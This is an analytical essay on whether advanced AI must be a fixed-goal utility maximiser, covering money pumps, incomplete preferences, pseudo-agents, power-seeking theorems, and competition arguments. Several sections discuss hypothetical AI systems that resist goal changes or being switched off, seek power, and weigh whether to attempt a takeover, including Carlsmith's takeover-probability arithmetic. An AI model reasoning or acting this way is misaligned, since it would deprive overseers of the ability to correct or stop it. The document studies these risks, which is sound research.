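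Bales calls this "quasi-exploitation", because the agent isn't certain to lose. Each penny buys a real reduction in a risk it cares about enormously. His example is an AI that counts the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and would pay a fixed price to remove any chance of it. A swindler could try to get £100 from this AI by promising to prevent infinite suffering. But the AI would ask whether the swindler was lying and whether £100 could do more good elsewhere, so it might be hard to swindle.

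A defender could drop continuity and use one of several more permissive theories that mathematicians have worked out. Bales worries that such a theory may permit so much that it predicts very little. He is more sympathetic to keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption, of the kind modellers make in many fields.

This gap in the proof does little to support the critics' case. An agent that violates continuity is not a standard expected-utility maximiser, but it can be at least as single-minded as one. For example, an agent might care a little about ecosystems but never risk even one paperclip for any number of them.

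### Agents with no ranking

Completeness matters much more. Thornley points out that an agent can lack a preference between X and Y in two ways, and indifference is only one of them. Completeness seems obvious at first because an agent that has to choose will choose something, and if it has no preference, we might call it indifferent.

Suppose someone offers you either of two pots, each containing ten dollar bills, and you don't mind which you get. If one pot gains an eleventh dollar, you prefer it, which shows that you were indifferent. Suppose instead that the choice is between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. You may have no preference here either, but adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make you prefer it. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with even one such gap violates completeness, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

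One money pump is aimed at agents with gaps in their preferences. Let A be the egg, A− the same egg with a scratch, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between B and each egg. It first chooses between taking A and moving on. If it moves on, it chooses between B and A−. It might move on, since it doesn't prefer A to B, and it might then take A−, since it doesn't prefer B to A−. It would end up with the scratched egg when it could have had the unscratched one.

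However, the agent's preferences don't force it to do this. Thornley proposes that the agent never take an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. It would then refuse the scratched egg after passing up the perfect one, and take the album. This policy protects it against every money pump for completeness.

Thornley also shows that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as the agent knows which trades are coming, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Such an agent gives up an option only if it considers at least one later option no worse, so the policy always leaves it something to take. The policy would conflict with the agent's preferences only if it ruled out an option the agent preferred to the one left over. But the policy rules out only options worse than the one the agent gave up, so by transitivity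 the option left over would also be worse than the one it gave up. Every later option would then be worse, and the agent would not have moved on.

Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book, the most thorough treatment of money pumps, gives money-pump arguments for the other axioms. According to Thornley, these all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

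Gaps would also affect the argument for goal preservation. An agent with a gap between keeping its present goal and adopting a revised one would prefer neither, even if one option were made slightly better or worse. Its preferences would then give it no reason to accept even a small loss to prevent the revision.

Bales has doubts about this. In a note, he says that Thornley is asking whether advanced AI will decide by maximising expected utility, whereas he is asking only whether the model fits its behaviour. For that purpose, he suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds, though he doesn't argue this in detail. One consideration in his favour is that the policy makes an agent with gaps in its preferences behave as if it had fewer. After choosing the album over the egg, it will refuse to exchange the album for a scratched egg, just as an agent that preferred the album would.

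A critic discussing *There are no coherence theorems* asked for a concrete and sensible case in which a highly intelligent, powerful and economically useful system has incomplete preferences. Thornley replied that he was working on it. His argument shows that the threat of sure losses doesn't compel an agent to rank all its options, but not that developers will build agents with gaps in their preferences, or that the gaps would fall where they make the agents safer.

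### Would a capable system bother to be consistent?

Even if there were a flawless money pump for every axiom, advanced AI would satisfy the axioms only if something made it do so. Bales considers the pressures that could have this effect: developers work hard to make systems competent, the more competent systems get the money and survive, and AI increasingly helps to improve AI. If being open to money pumps makes a system less competent, these pressures should tend to remove that weakness.

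But competition has not removed it from other successful agents. Many company boards decide by majority vote, for example. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Suppose a company's three directors decide by majority vote. Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice choose Z over X. The board's preferences are circular even though each director's are consistent. In theory a trader could exploit this to take money from the company indefinitely, yet companies in fiercely competitive markets keep using majority votes. Bales concludes that either the weakness costs them little or voting has advantages that outweigh it. A board can also protect itself by refusing to reopen decisions, which resembles Thornley's policy.

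More intelligence might make consistency harder. Psychologists have observed that people violate the axioms while many other animals come close to satisfying them. A mind that notices more about the world can have preferences about more things, which gives it more opportunities to contradict itself. Bales describes this evidence as suggestive at most.

His main argument is that making an AI's preferences perfectly consistent may not be worth the effort. To pump money from an AI, somebody has to know about a flaw in its preferences, want to exploit it, and have the right goods to trade. For most flaws, no such person will ever come along, though somebody with access to the AI's code might find more of them. A perfectly consistent AI would also still be vulnerable to the usual ways people take advantage of each other, such as lying, making threats and knowing more about the stock market, so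 an engineer with limited time might do better to teach it finance than to fix its preferences.

The amount of computation required is a more serious problem. If an agent describes the world in enough detail, no feasible computer can work out which action has the highest expected utility, and an agent that merely acted as if it had done so would still need to solve the same problem somehow. It could simplify its picture of the world, but then it would miss things. Bales doesn't think this is decisive, because an agent could approximate the ideal with a reasonable amount of computation.

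He also describes a case in which an AI has a reason to keep its preferences inconsistent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it is designing its successor. To make the successor consistent, it has to remove at least one of these preferences, and the resulting machine might prefer A to C. The successor would then spend resources to exchange C for A, which the designer would see as a change for the worse because it prefers C to A.

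These arguments count against the claim that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms perfectly, but not against a weaker claim that Bales himself finds plausible. This is that AI will tend to come closer to the ideal in situations it meets often, and closer still where someone is likely to exploit it. The weaker claim makes the fixed-goal model useful for some predictions. For example, a trading system will probably not let its competitors profit by selling it the same shares over and over. But the claim gives less support to the most alarming predictions, in which a superintelligence takes control of the world, because no such system will have met that situation before and there may be nobody left to exploit it.

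### Everything maximises something

We could not predict what an AI will do just from proof that it will maximise expected utility. Bales imagines an agent that starts with an apple, pays a penny to exchange it for a banana, pays another to exchange that for a carrot, and pays a third to get an apple back. The agent's preferences may be consistent, even though it looks like the victim of a money pump. If it wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, it spent three pennies to get what it wanted at each moment.

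In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function, such as one that gives one point for each action the agent actually takes and none for any other action. Even a robot that does nothing but twitch maximises a function of this kind perfectly. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about histories, noting that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. Since twitching is not what anyone means by pursuing a goal, Shah concluded that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour.

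Some defenders accept Shah's logic but think it misses the purpose of the coherence argument. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls his reasoning technically sound but says it overlooks an important connection between satisfying the axioms and pursuing goals. Shah's argument works only if the utility function can refer to the agent's own actions, whereas people who worry about advanced AI usually have in mind a machine whose goals concern outcomes.

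*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* assumes this restriction. In its model, the present state and the agent's action fully determine the next state. The agent gets no reward along the way and can value only the state of the world at some final time, so it could still twitch but couldn't value twitching for its own sake.

In a world like this, an agent's behaviour can be inconsistent with every utility function that ranks some final states above others. Suppose the agent can reach either X or Y from each of two starting points, and goes to X from one and Y from the other. The first choice is optimal only if X is worth at least as much as Y, and the second only if Y is worth at least as much as X, so the two must be equal in value. If the same happens with every pair of final states, the agent must value them all equally, and then any behaviour would count as optimal. An agent that reliably steers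 towards some outcomes and away from others does not fit that description.

However, the argument depends heavily on the assumption that an agent cares only about final results. People also care about how they get those results. Someone who refuses to lie, even when lying would help and nobody would find out, is not confused about her goals. An AI could have similar commitments and still satisfy the axioms.

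Bales accepts that the model becomes informative once we know something about an AI's utility function. If the function gave one point for every game of chess won, anywhere and at any time, with no upper limit, an AI that maximised it would have much the same reasons as Omohundro's robot to survive and acquire resources. But those predictions come mainly from what the function rewards and how widely it applies, and much less from the AI's consistency. Developers are unlikely to spend billions of dollars on a machine that twitches, but the axioms don't rule one out.

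### Leaning towards a goal

A system can be useful and clever but only loosely directed at a goal, somewhere between the robot that twitches and the perfect maximiser. Katja Grace calls such systems "pseudo-agents" in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" means existential risk. A pseudo-agent tends to bring about some outcome in a range of circumstances, but it doesn't take every opportunity to do so.

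Grace imagines a series of thermostats that aim to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The simplest switches the heating on and off. A better one adjusts the heat more cleverly, and an even better one also controls the windows. A machine far along the series improves the house, buys research, influences the local culture and builds a mining empire, all to control the temperature. Only a system near that end of the series resembles the paperclip maximiser, and far less capable thermostats already provide most of what a householder wants.

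Some systems may have no tendency to become utility maximisers. Grace describes one made entirely of reflexes, such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". With enough well-chosen reflexes, it could tidy a house reliably. It wouldn't look for new ways to make houses tidy, and it wouldn't make itself more consistent unless one of its reflexes happened to do so.

Trying to become more consistent doesn't always work either. Grace gives the example of a mind that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. But its preferences are still circular, because it prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, yet now values bananas, oranges and pears equally. Grace thinks such failures are probably rarer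 than successful repairs, but says she doesn't know.

Grace also doubts that customers want a perfect maximiser. Employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who advance the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. If maximisers tend to cause disasters whenever their goals are slightly wrong, they will also cause many smaller embarrassments, and buyers will notice. She expects the market to favour systems that do most of what their users want without the worst side effects. She adds that these systems may still have more agency than is good for society, since some of the harm will fall on people other than their users.

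Grace accepts that coherence arguments create some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, and had argued this against Shah a year earlier in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She later argued that the pressure has limited strength, and that nobody has measured how fast it acts on a given system or how close to a perfect utility maximiser a system must come before it is dangerous. People are also pseudo-agents, and she finds them close enough to utility maximisers to be alarming.

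### Ironing out the wrinkles

One defender, Nate Soares of MIRI, accepts nearly all of this as a description of the AI systems we are likely to see first. In *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"* (2023), he expects the first artificial minds to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess", with no distinct part that contains the goal. What such a mind ends up doing would depend on how it reflects and resolves its internal tensions. But Soares believes that by the time an AI is a full superintelligence, it will have removed many of its inconsistencies and will be oriented around a particular goal, at least in its behaviour. He adds that by then it won't let anyone change that goal.

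Soares states this as his belief and says the essay is not meant to argue for it. One reader questioned it, arguing that humans, the only general intelligences we know of, seem to remain somewhat uncertain about their goals. An AI might also find that several concrete aims fit its idea of its goal equally well.

Another participant in the discussion gave a reason to expect the tensions to disappear. In the example, an AI that wants to make water discovers that ordinary water and heavy water contain different forms of hydrogen. Part of it wants only ordinary water, part wants only heavy water, and each part controls the machinery for half the week. Each part has a reason to disable the other or, if it can't, to make peace with it.

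For example, suppose each part has enough resources to make 50 tonnes a week, but uses 20 tonnes' worth to undo the other's work and guard its own. The AI then makes 30 tonnes of each kind. If the parts merge into a single agent that wants equal amounts of both kinds, it makes 50 tonnes of each. Both parts gain by their own standards, so a mind whose parts can negotiate should end up with one consistent goal.

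This is a better argument than the money pump. It doesn't require a swindler, because the AI loses resources through its own internal conflict, and the losses grow with the scale of what it does. It also suggests why a more capable mind would be more consistent, since it would be better at noticing the waste and finding a compromise between the conflicting parts. But the argument applies only to conflicts that use up resources. An AI with a gap between two aims wastes nothing if it takes whichever opportunity comes along and never undoes its own work.

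The merged agent may not keep either of the goals its parts started with. If one part of an AI wants paperclips and the other cares about people, the result may be a compromise or a victory for either side, depending on their relative strength when they merge. The process Soares describes could therefore produce a fixed goal, but this doesn't support the idea that the goal will be simple.

### Consistent, but open to revision

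The axioms require preferences to be consistent but do not limit how complicated they can be. An agent that weighs a thousand considerations can satisfy the axioms as easily as one that counts paperclips, provided it makes consistent trade-offs. Bales mentions possible reasons to expect advanced AI to have simple utility functions. Such functions are easier to compute with, and successful agents may generally favour simplicity. These are additional hypotheses about how minds work, and no representation theorem supports them.

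A consistent agent can also abandon its present aim. The machine that makes paperclips until it finds something worthier can satisfy all four axioms by ranking courses of events in which it switches at the right moment above those in which it keeps making paperclips. The critics' reflective superintelligence could therefore be a utility maximiser in the formal sense.

The axioms also concern an agent's preferences at a single time, so an agent that prefers A today and B tomorrow doesn't violate them. If it switched back and forth every day, a trader could profit by charging it one unit for each exchange, which gives it a reason not to waver. But a man who buys a motorbike at 20 and pays a dealer to take it away at 60 has changed his mind only once, for reasons he could explain, and nobody can profit by making him do it again. The threat of sure losses is therefore a reason to avoid endless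 wavering, but gives much less support to never changing one's mind. If he had foreseen the change at 20 and tried to prevent it, his reason would have been that it threatened what he wanted then, which is the argument for goal preservation, not an argument about coherence.

### Seeking power without maximising

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that the worrying predictions about survival and resources apply only to perfect maximisers. Earlier work by Turner and others had shown that, in settings the agent can fully observe, most reward functions have an optimal policy that stays alive or keeps options open. The 2022 paper extends this kind of result to agents that are not optimal.

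Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six ways to assign them:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | A maximiser chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
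| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Pac-Man stays alive under four of the six assignments, because there are two outcomes on the right and one on the left. For every assignment that makes death the best outcome, there are two ways to swap the numbers so that a fruit is best instead.

Turner and Tadepalli noticed that this reasoning doesn't depend on maximising. It requires only that the decision-making procedure be "retargetable", meaning that someone can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another by rearranging its settings. Suppose every setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has *n* rearrangements that lead to the larger set, and no two of these coincide. Then, among the rearrangements of any given setting, at least *n* times as many lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. Staying alive leads to the larger set because a dead agent can't do anything else.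 They count staying alive as seeking power, by which they mean moving to positions from which an agent could do well under a wide range of goals.

Some very stupid procedures meet the condition. One picks an outcome at random, so it avoids the ghost two times in three. Another takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and walks into the ghost only if the number is 1. Neither maximises the utilities in the table. A procedure that always walks into the ghost, whatever its settings, is not retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

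The paper also considers the opening of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game that AI systems long found very difficult. The player can move up, down, left or right, or jump. If a system always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many arrangements of the rewards lead it to choose one of the other four actions as lead it to move down.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful training methods will also be more retargetable, because people want to direct the same method at many tasks. If so, the property that makes general AI valuable would also tend to make it seek power. The result would not apply to a system that nobody could redirect, but few people would want to buy such a system.

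Goal reflection is therefore less reassuring for critics. An agent that expects its goals to change but can't predict how has a reason to keep its options open, and so a reason to avoid being switched off, which would leave it with none.

The result is limited in an important way because it counts possible settings without showing which ones developers will use. Pac-Man walks into the ghost under two of the six assignments, but a programmer who wanted that could choose one of those two every time. The count would predict an AI's behaviour only if its developers chose its settings more or less blindly, or if training gave it goals they had not chosen.

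## Which goals would training and competition favour?

Turner and Tadepalli counted the goals a machine could have. The goals real machines will have depend on how developers train them, and on which of them then spread and gain resources. According to the default claim, neither training nor competition makes a superintelligence with a trivial goal unlikely. Some critics accept that such a machine is possible and dispute only this claim.

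### An argument from competition

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace (2026) disputes the idea that a trivial goal would plausibly survive realistic training, self-modification and competition. The writer accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist and that intelligence does not imply human morality.

According to this argument, an AI that maximises paperclips has to do extra work to preserve its goal. The concept of a paperclip suits a world of everyday objects, so when the AI revises its basic picture of the world, it has to use computation to work out again what counts as a paperclip. It also has to check that each change it makes to itself leaves the goal intact, and reject any improvement that might change it. A rival that values capability for its own sake has less of this work to do, because almost anything that makes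 it smarter or gives it more options already serves its goal. The rival therefore grows faster and, in a long enough contest, beats the paperclip maximiser.

Lumpenspace argues that continued competition across many environments should favour intelligence over any specialised trait, because a claw or a shell helps an animal in one kind of environment while intelligence helps in nearly all of them. Lumpenspace predicts that the winners will be systems that first sought greater intelligence as a means and came to seek it as an end.

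This outcome might not be good for people. Lumpenspace says that such a superintelligence might be cold and wholly indifferent to our survival, and that most of the near-term danger probably comes from much cruder systems with access to money, laboratories and computer networks.

### Land and the intelligence pill

The argument comes from the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that final goals converge, a view Taylor rejected. Omohundro had described self-protection, efficiency and gathering resources as means to almost any end. Land holds that these are the only final goals that matter, and that every final value nature has produced is an exaggeration of something that began as a means. He regards the growth of intelligence as the strongest of these drives and expects an AI that pursues it to outcompete any AI tied to an outside purpose. He welcomes this result, even if it means the end of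 humanity.

Land argues against goal preservation with a variation on a well-known thought experiment. In the original, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he foresees that he would then kill people. Land offers him a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he can't predict without taking it. Land thinks that refusing this pill means putting one's present values above the ability to work out what to do, and that anyone who defends the refusal by reasoning concedes the authority of reason.

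But Gandhi can weigh an unpredictable change by his present values, as he would any other gamble. Suppose he expects to save 100 lives without the pill, save 1,000 if he takes it and keeps his values, and cause 5,000 deaths if he takes it and loses them. He should take it only if he is more than 85% sure that he will keep his values. This calculation already ranks Gandhi's values above intelligence, as Land could object, but Gandhi has no other values to decide with. Trusting reason to find the truth doesn't commit him to wanting whatever a cleverer version of himself would want.

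The argument from competition is stronger because it doesn't depend on persuading any agent to accept a change in its goals. If systems that protect their goals lose to systems that don't, the survivors will be those that let their goals change.

### How large would the cost have to be?

The usual reply is that a paperclip maximiser can pursue science and computing power as means, for as long as it needs them. Lumpenspace accepts this but argues that maintaining the goal is still a burden, and that competition tests whether a system's motives last through a long period of change. The essay does not estimate the size of this burden.

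The argument depends on how large the disadvantage is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that even if an agent loses something to money pumps because its preferences are inconsistent, this may matter much less to its success than its charisma or energy. The disadvantage of keeping a goal may be similarly small.

A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a capability-seeking rival start with equal resources and both grow exponentially, but the work of maintaining its goal slows the paperclip maximiser's growth by a fraction *c*. In the time the rival takes to double *n* times, the paperclip maximiser doubles (1 − *c*)*n* times. The ratio of the rival's resources to the paperclip maximiser's is then

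$$\frac{R}{P} = 2^{cn}$$

A system that began with a one-gigawatt data centre and ended with the whole energy output of the Sun would double about 58 times. After that, the distances between stars would probably limit growth more than the quality of anyone's thinking. With *n* at 58, the results are:

| Growth lost to maintaining the goal | Rival's resources relative to the paperclip maximiser's | Paperclip maximiser's share of the total |
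|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 times | 2% |
| 5% | 7.5 times | 12% |
| 1% | 1.5 times | 40% |
| 0.1% | 1.04 times | 49% |

Growing 10% more slowly than its rival would nearly eliminate the paperclip maximiser. If it grew only 1% more slowly, it would still hold two-fifths of the solar system's energy. If it also began with eight times the rival's resources, the rival would need 300 doublings to catch up at a 1% difference in growth, and 30 at a 10% difference.

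Working out what "paperclip" means in a new physics would probably take only a small share of the system's resources, because the task is of roughly fixed size and the system keeps growing. If the task would occupy the whole of the original system for a week, after ten doublings it would occupy about a thousandth of the system for the same week. The paperclip maximiser could also postpone most of the work. While the contest lasts, it needs energy and computers, not paperclips, so it could store a careful description of its goal and settle the hard cases later.

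A paperclip maximiser can put off making paperclips while it grows, but it can't so easily put off checking its own modifications, because it has to remain a system that will eventually return to making paperclips. These checks probably slow its growth more than making paperclips would. If it rewrites itself thousands of times, and each rewrite has to pass a slow inspection, it could easily lose several per cent of its growth.

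However, the paperclip maximiser's disadvantage is only the extra growth it loses compared with its rival, and the rival loses some too. "Intelligence" and "capability" also change their meaning as a mind's picture of the world changes. One reader of the essay pointed out that there are endlessly many ways to become more intelligent, just as there are endlessly many directions in which to pursue mathematics. A system that wants to be more intelligent must decide which of them count, and check that a rewrite which raises its score on today's tests hasn't damaged an ability the tests miss. If these checks reduce its growth by 4% and the paperclip maximiser's checks reduce its growth by 5%, the paperclip maximiser grows only about 1% less.

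Competition may not favour the most intelligent system. Thinking uses energy, so there is pressure against any intelligence that isn't useful enough to justify the energy it uses. Another reader of the essay gave the example of ants, which are very successful without being clever, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, quickly changing programs might beat a few brilliant ones. The reply in the discussion was that ants are not competing with us for control of the world, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. This is a fair reply about ants, but it supports only the view that competition favours as much intelligence as is useful, and a system can have that much without valuing intelligence for its own sake.

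### What would count against it

Lumpenspace says the argument would be weakened if increasingly capable models perfectly preserved their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world. It would also be weakened if self-modifying systems protected the goals they inherit without drifting towards expanding their options in general, if reflection tended to leave narrow goals in place, or if agents with rigid targets routinely beat agents that optimise for intelligence in complex environments.

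The first of these is a poor test of which side is right, because most people who fear superintelligence also expect AI systems to end up with goals other than their training targets. They disagree with lumpenspace about what those goals will be. The contest between rigid and capability-seeking agents would be more informative. Researchers could simulate it, vary the resources needed to maintain a goal, and see at what level the rigid agents start to lose.

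It would be hard to tell which kind of goal a single powerful system had by observing it. Lumpenspace expects the winners of the competition to direct more and more of their behaviour towards increasing their own intelligence, but according to the instrumental convergence thesis, a paperclip maximiser would do the same. The two would look alike as long as they had serious competition, and might differ visibly only once it was over and the maximiser began making paperclips.

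### Could one early winner end the competition?

If a system with a trivial goal can win early and prevent anyone else from competing, it doesn't need to survive an endless contest. Lumpenspace calls this the strongest objection. In the model, a paperclip maximiser with eight times its rival's resources might shut the rival down after two or three doublings, long before a 1% difference in growth had any effect.

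Lumpenspace replies that a winner that controlled everything would still have to repair itself, police its own descendants, and watch for threats it couldn't fully predict. These are hard problems, so the pressure to become more intelligent would continue. In the comments, lumpenspace adds that Rome and the British Empire each dominated its own world for a time, but neither escaped competition in the end.

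The reply shows that the winner would need to keep thinking hard, but it could do all of this for the sake of paperclips. The goal would disappear only if something replaced the winner with a system that lacked it, and the winner has eliminated the obvious candidates for doing so. The empires lost power to outside rivals and to subjects who had never fully shared their rulers' aims. Whether an AI would face anything similar depends on whether parts of it could develop different goals.

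An essay in the magazine Palladium argues that intelligence can't stably serve an arbitrary goal, and that the orthogonality thesis is therefore false. It criticises the idea of a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a single agent that controls the whole world order. The essay holds that minds and states are only ever partly unified, mostly while they struggle against something outside themselves. An agent that had conquered everything would have no outside enemy, so its departments, data centres and distant colonies would start to compete with one another. This conflict would destroy any value that didn't help the factions survive.

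One weakness of the comparison with human institutions is that departments fight over budgets largely because their managers care about their own budgets. Suppose instead that AIs in two data centres both want as many paperclips in the world as possible, and that the western one can make 60 from a kilogram of steel while the eastern one can make 50. Both prefer the western one to have the steel. They may disagree about the facts, but each has a reason to tell the other the truth. Palladium maintains that practical interests would divide the parts of a singleton even if they agreed on ultimate values. That is much less plausible for copies whose only interest is the shared goal.

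The argument is stronger when combined with the problem of translating a goal. Two colonies many light years apart might each make new discoveries and settle borderline cases differently, such as whether a clip a few molecules long counts as a paperclip. They would then have different goals, though neither had abandoned the original one, and no shared standard for deciding who was right. This might well lead to conflict, though more probably between two kinds of paperclip maximiser than between paperclip maximisers and something wiser.

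The Palladium essay also appeals to mathematics. MIRI's researchers spent years trying to design agents that would provably keep their values and co-operate with copies of themselves. The essay says that this programme failed, and links the failure to results such as Gödel's theorem that a consistent mathematical system rich enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Such results do limit what an agent can prove about itself and its successors, but they don't show that its values will change. An agent without a proof may still have excellent evidence that its values will last, as engineers have that most bridges will stand.

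The essay is no more comforting than lumpenspace's. It says that AI with fully general abilities will cause human extinction if it works, and that slowing development has some merit because it would give the world longer to adapt. Even if an early winner lost its unity after a million years, it would have had plenty of time to use up the Earth.

### Does anyone hold the view under attack?

Several commenters told lumpenspace that nobody believes the claim the essay sets out to refute. One said that people who worry about AI routinely discuss how hard it is to preserve a goal when one's picture of the world changes. This commenter reads the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build in a universe with no competitors. On that reading, the thesis never implied that competition makes every goal equally likely, an idea the commenter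 considers trivially false.

Yudkowsky's wording largely supports the commenter. Taylor quotes his strong form of the thesis, in which creating an agent that pursues a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. This is a stronger claim than that such an agent is possible, because it also means the agent wouldn't have to be awkward or inefficient. But the claim is still about designs, and a simple design may never arise from training or survive in a market.

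One of the essay's defenders answered that people often use the thesis more loosely, to dismiss the suggestion that an AI would adopt a complex and interesting goal instead of something like paperclips. Some evidence supports this. Everitt and colleagues moved from the possibility claim to a prediction within a few sentences, and a participant in the discussion quoted a small online poll in which 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. The essay therefore corrects a real mistake. It is a much weaker argument against people who fear superintelligence for reasons that do not involve a simple goal, including the two best-known defenders of that fear.

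### Goals that nobody chose

The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) is that people will, by default, lose control of any superhuman AI they build, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say the most likely outcome is that the AI consumes the Earth for resources "in pursuit of some end". Their prediction doesn't depend on which end it is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a blog post also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the AI they fear as pursuing "whatever strange goal it ended up with".

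Training can give an AI system strange goals. Developers adjust a modern system until it behaves in ways they reward, rather than writing a goal into it, and many different motives could produce the same rewarded behaviour. Suppose developers reward a system for answers that users rate highly. The system might acquire the goal of helping users, of getting high ratings, or of producing text with some feature that has no name in any human language. All three goals could lead to the same answers during training, but to very different conduct in a system powerful enough to control its users, manufacture its own ratings or fill the world with text that has that feature.

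Yudkowsky and Soares expect a large and tangled collection of such motives. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, they argue that in an AI with a huge mix of preferences, "at least one is likely to be open-ended", meaning that the AI can always satisfy it a little better with more matter and energy. If an AI had 20 preferences, each with an independent 10% chance of being open-ended, the chance of having at least one open-ended preference would be 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. An AI with even one such preference would have a use for everything, including the things people need. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, we tend to die as a side effect.

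In this argument, unlike the paperclip maximiser one, nobody programs a silly goal, and the resulting goal is not simple. Lumpenspace's objection that a trivial goal would take a lot of resources to maintain therefore applies only weakly, because the AI might have many goals, some of them fairly abstract. The critics also argue that a wise machine would outgrow such goals, and that objection still needs an answer.

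Lumpenspace argues that a machine able to conquer the world would surely notice that its goal is an accident of training. One reader predicted Yudkowsky would reply that the AI will notice but won't care. The reader added that he knew his own values were an accident of evolution and still cared about them. This reply seems right as far as it goes. Lumpenspace gives reasons why an AI might lose a goal that is a burden to keep, but no reason why learning where a goal came from should make the AI give it up.

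The reply is less complete for an AI with many motives than for a paperclip maximiser, because such an AI can use some of its motives to criticise others and might dislike having arbitrary ones. Yudkowsky and Soares's position allows for this. Soares expects an early AI to be an inconsistent mess that becomes more orderly as it reflects, so on their view it may well revise its goals. But they see no reason why the revised goals should include care for people, unless the AI already cared about people strongly enough for that motive to survive.

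### How human do safe motives have to be?

Carlsmith examines this argument in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, which he wrote in a personal capacity shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic. He concedes that the motives of AI systems built with present methods may be quite strange. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that if a superintelligence pursued a slightly wrong long-term goal to the extreme, it would create a world of almost no value to people.

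Carlsmith's main objection is that a safe AI only needs to follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power. It doesn't need a perfect long-term goal, because people don't have to trust it to run the universe. He compares it to a person who refuses to lie. She rejects any action that involves lying, but she isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, so she might refuse to lie today even if the refusal led her to tell five lies later.

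An AI could treat instructions in a similar way. If told to make money for ten years, it would plan ten years ahead because the instruction requires it, but it would stop when told to, even if stopping meant less money. This system plans very capably, but it is not the kind of fixed-goal optimiser that worries people, because its long-term aims change whenever its instructions do and it has no reason of its own to prevent that.

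Carlsmith also questions how strange the motives will be. Language models learn concepts such as honesty from human writing before anyone rewards them for being honest, and he thinks this makes training more likely to build motives from familiar human ideas. Evolution, by contrast, could not have aimed human motives directly at genetic success, because our ancestors had no such concept.

He then challenges the claim that an AI with one open-ended preference would try to take over the world. It might still decide against trying, depending on how good its other options are, how much it dislikes the methods involved and how much it fears failure. Suppose its best honest option is worth 100 to it, a successful takeover 130 and a failed one nothing, and that its dislike of the methods subtracts 10 from an attempt whether or not it succeeds. If *p* is the chance of success, an attempt is worth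 130*p* − 10, so the AI will try only if *p* is above about 85%.

Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the AI will be so powerful that it can take over very easily. In that case *p* is close to 1, and even a small ambition is enough to motivate an attempt. He is more interested in systems of intermediate ability, which could help people make later systems safe and would have little chance of taking over if people limited their opportunities.

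The same numbers show why it is hard to rely on an AI's dislike of certain methods. If that dislike subtracted 40 instead of 10, the AI would never attempt a takeover, even if it were certain to succeed. But if an open-ended preference made success worth 1,000, the AI would try as soon as its chance of success passed 14%. Carlsmith recognises that it is hard to give a constraint the right weight. He is wary of making prohibitions absolute, because an AI that would do anything to avoid the slightest risk of breaking a rule might be useless.

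An AI that won't lie may still find another way to take over. Writers on AI safety call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem, because blocking one harmful plan leads the system to the closest plan the block doesn't cover. Carlsmith counts it among the biggest difficulties for his approach.

Carlsmith argues that small errors in an AI's concepts matter less in a constraint than in a goal. His example is an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. If the two concepts disagree in one case in a thousand, an AI that uses schmonesty only to sort ordinary actions into permitted and forbidden will usually get them right. An AI that tries to create the most schmonest world possible will search for extreme cases, where the two concepts are most likely to differ. He draws the same contrast between recognising a picture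 of a cat and producing the most catlike picture possible.

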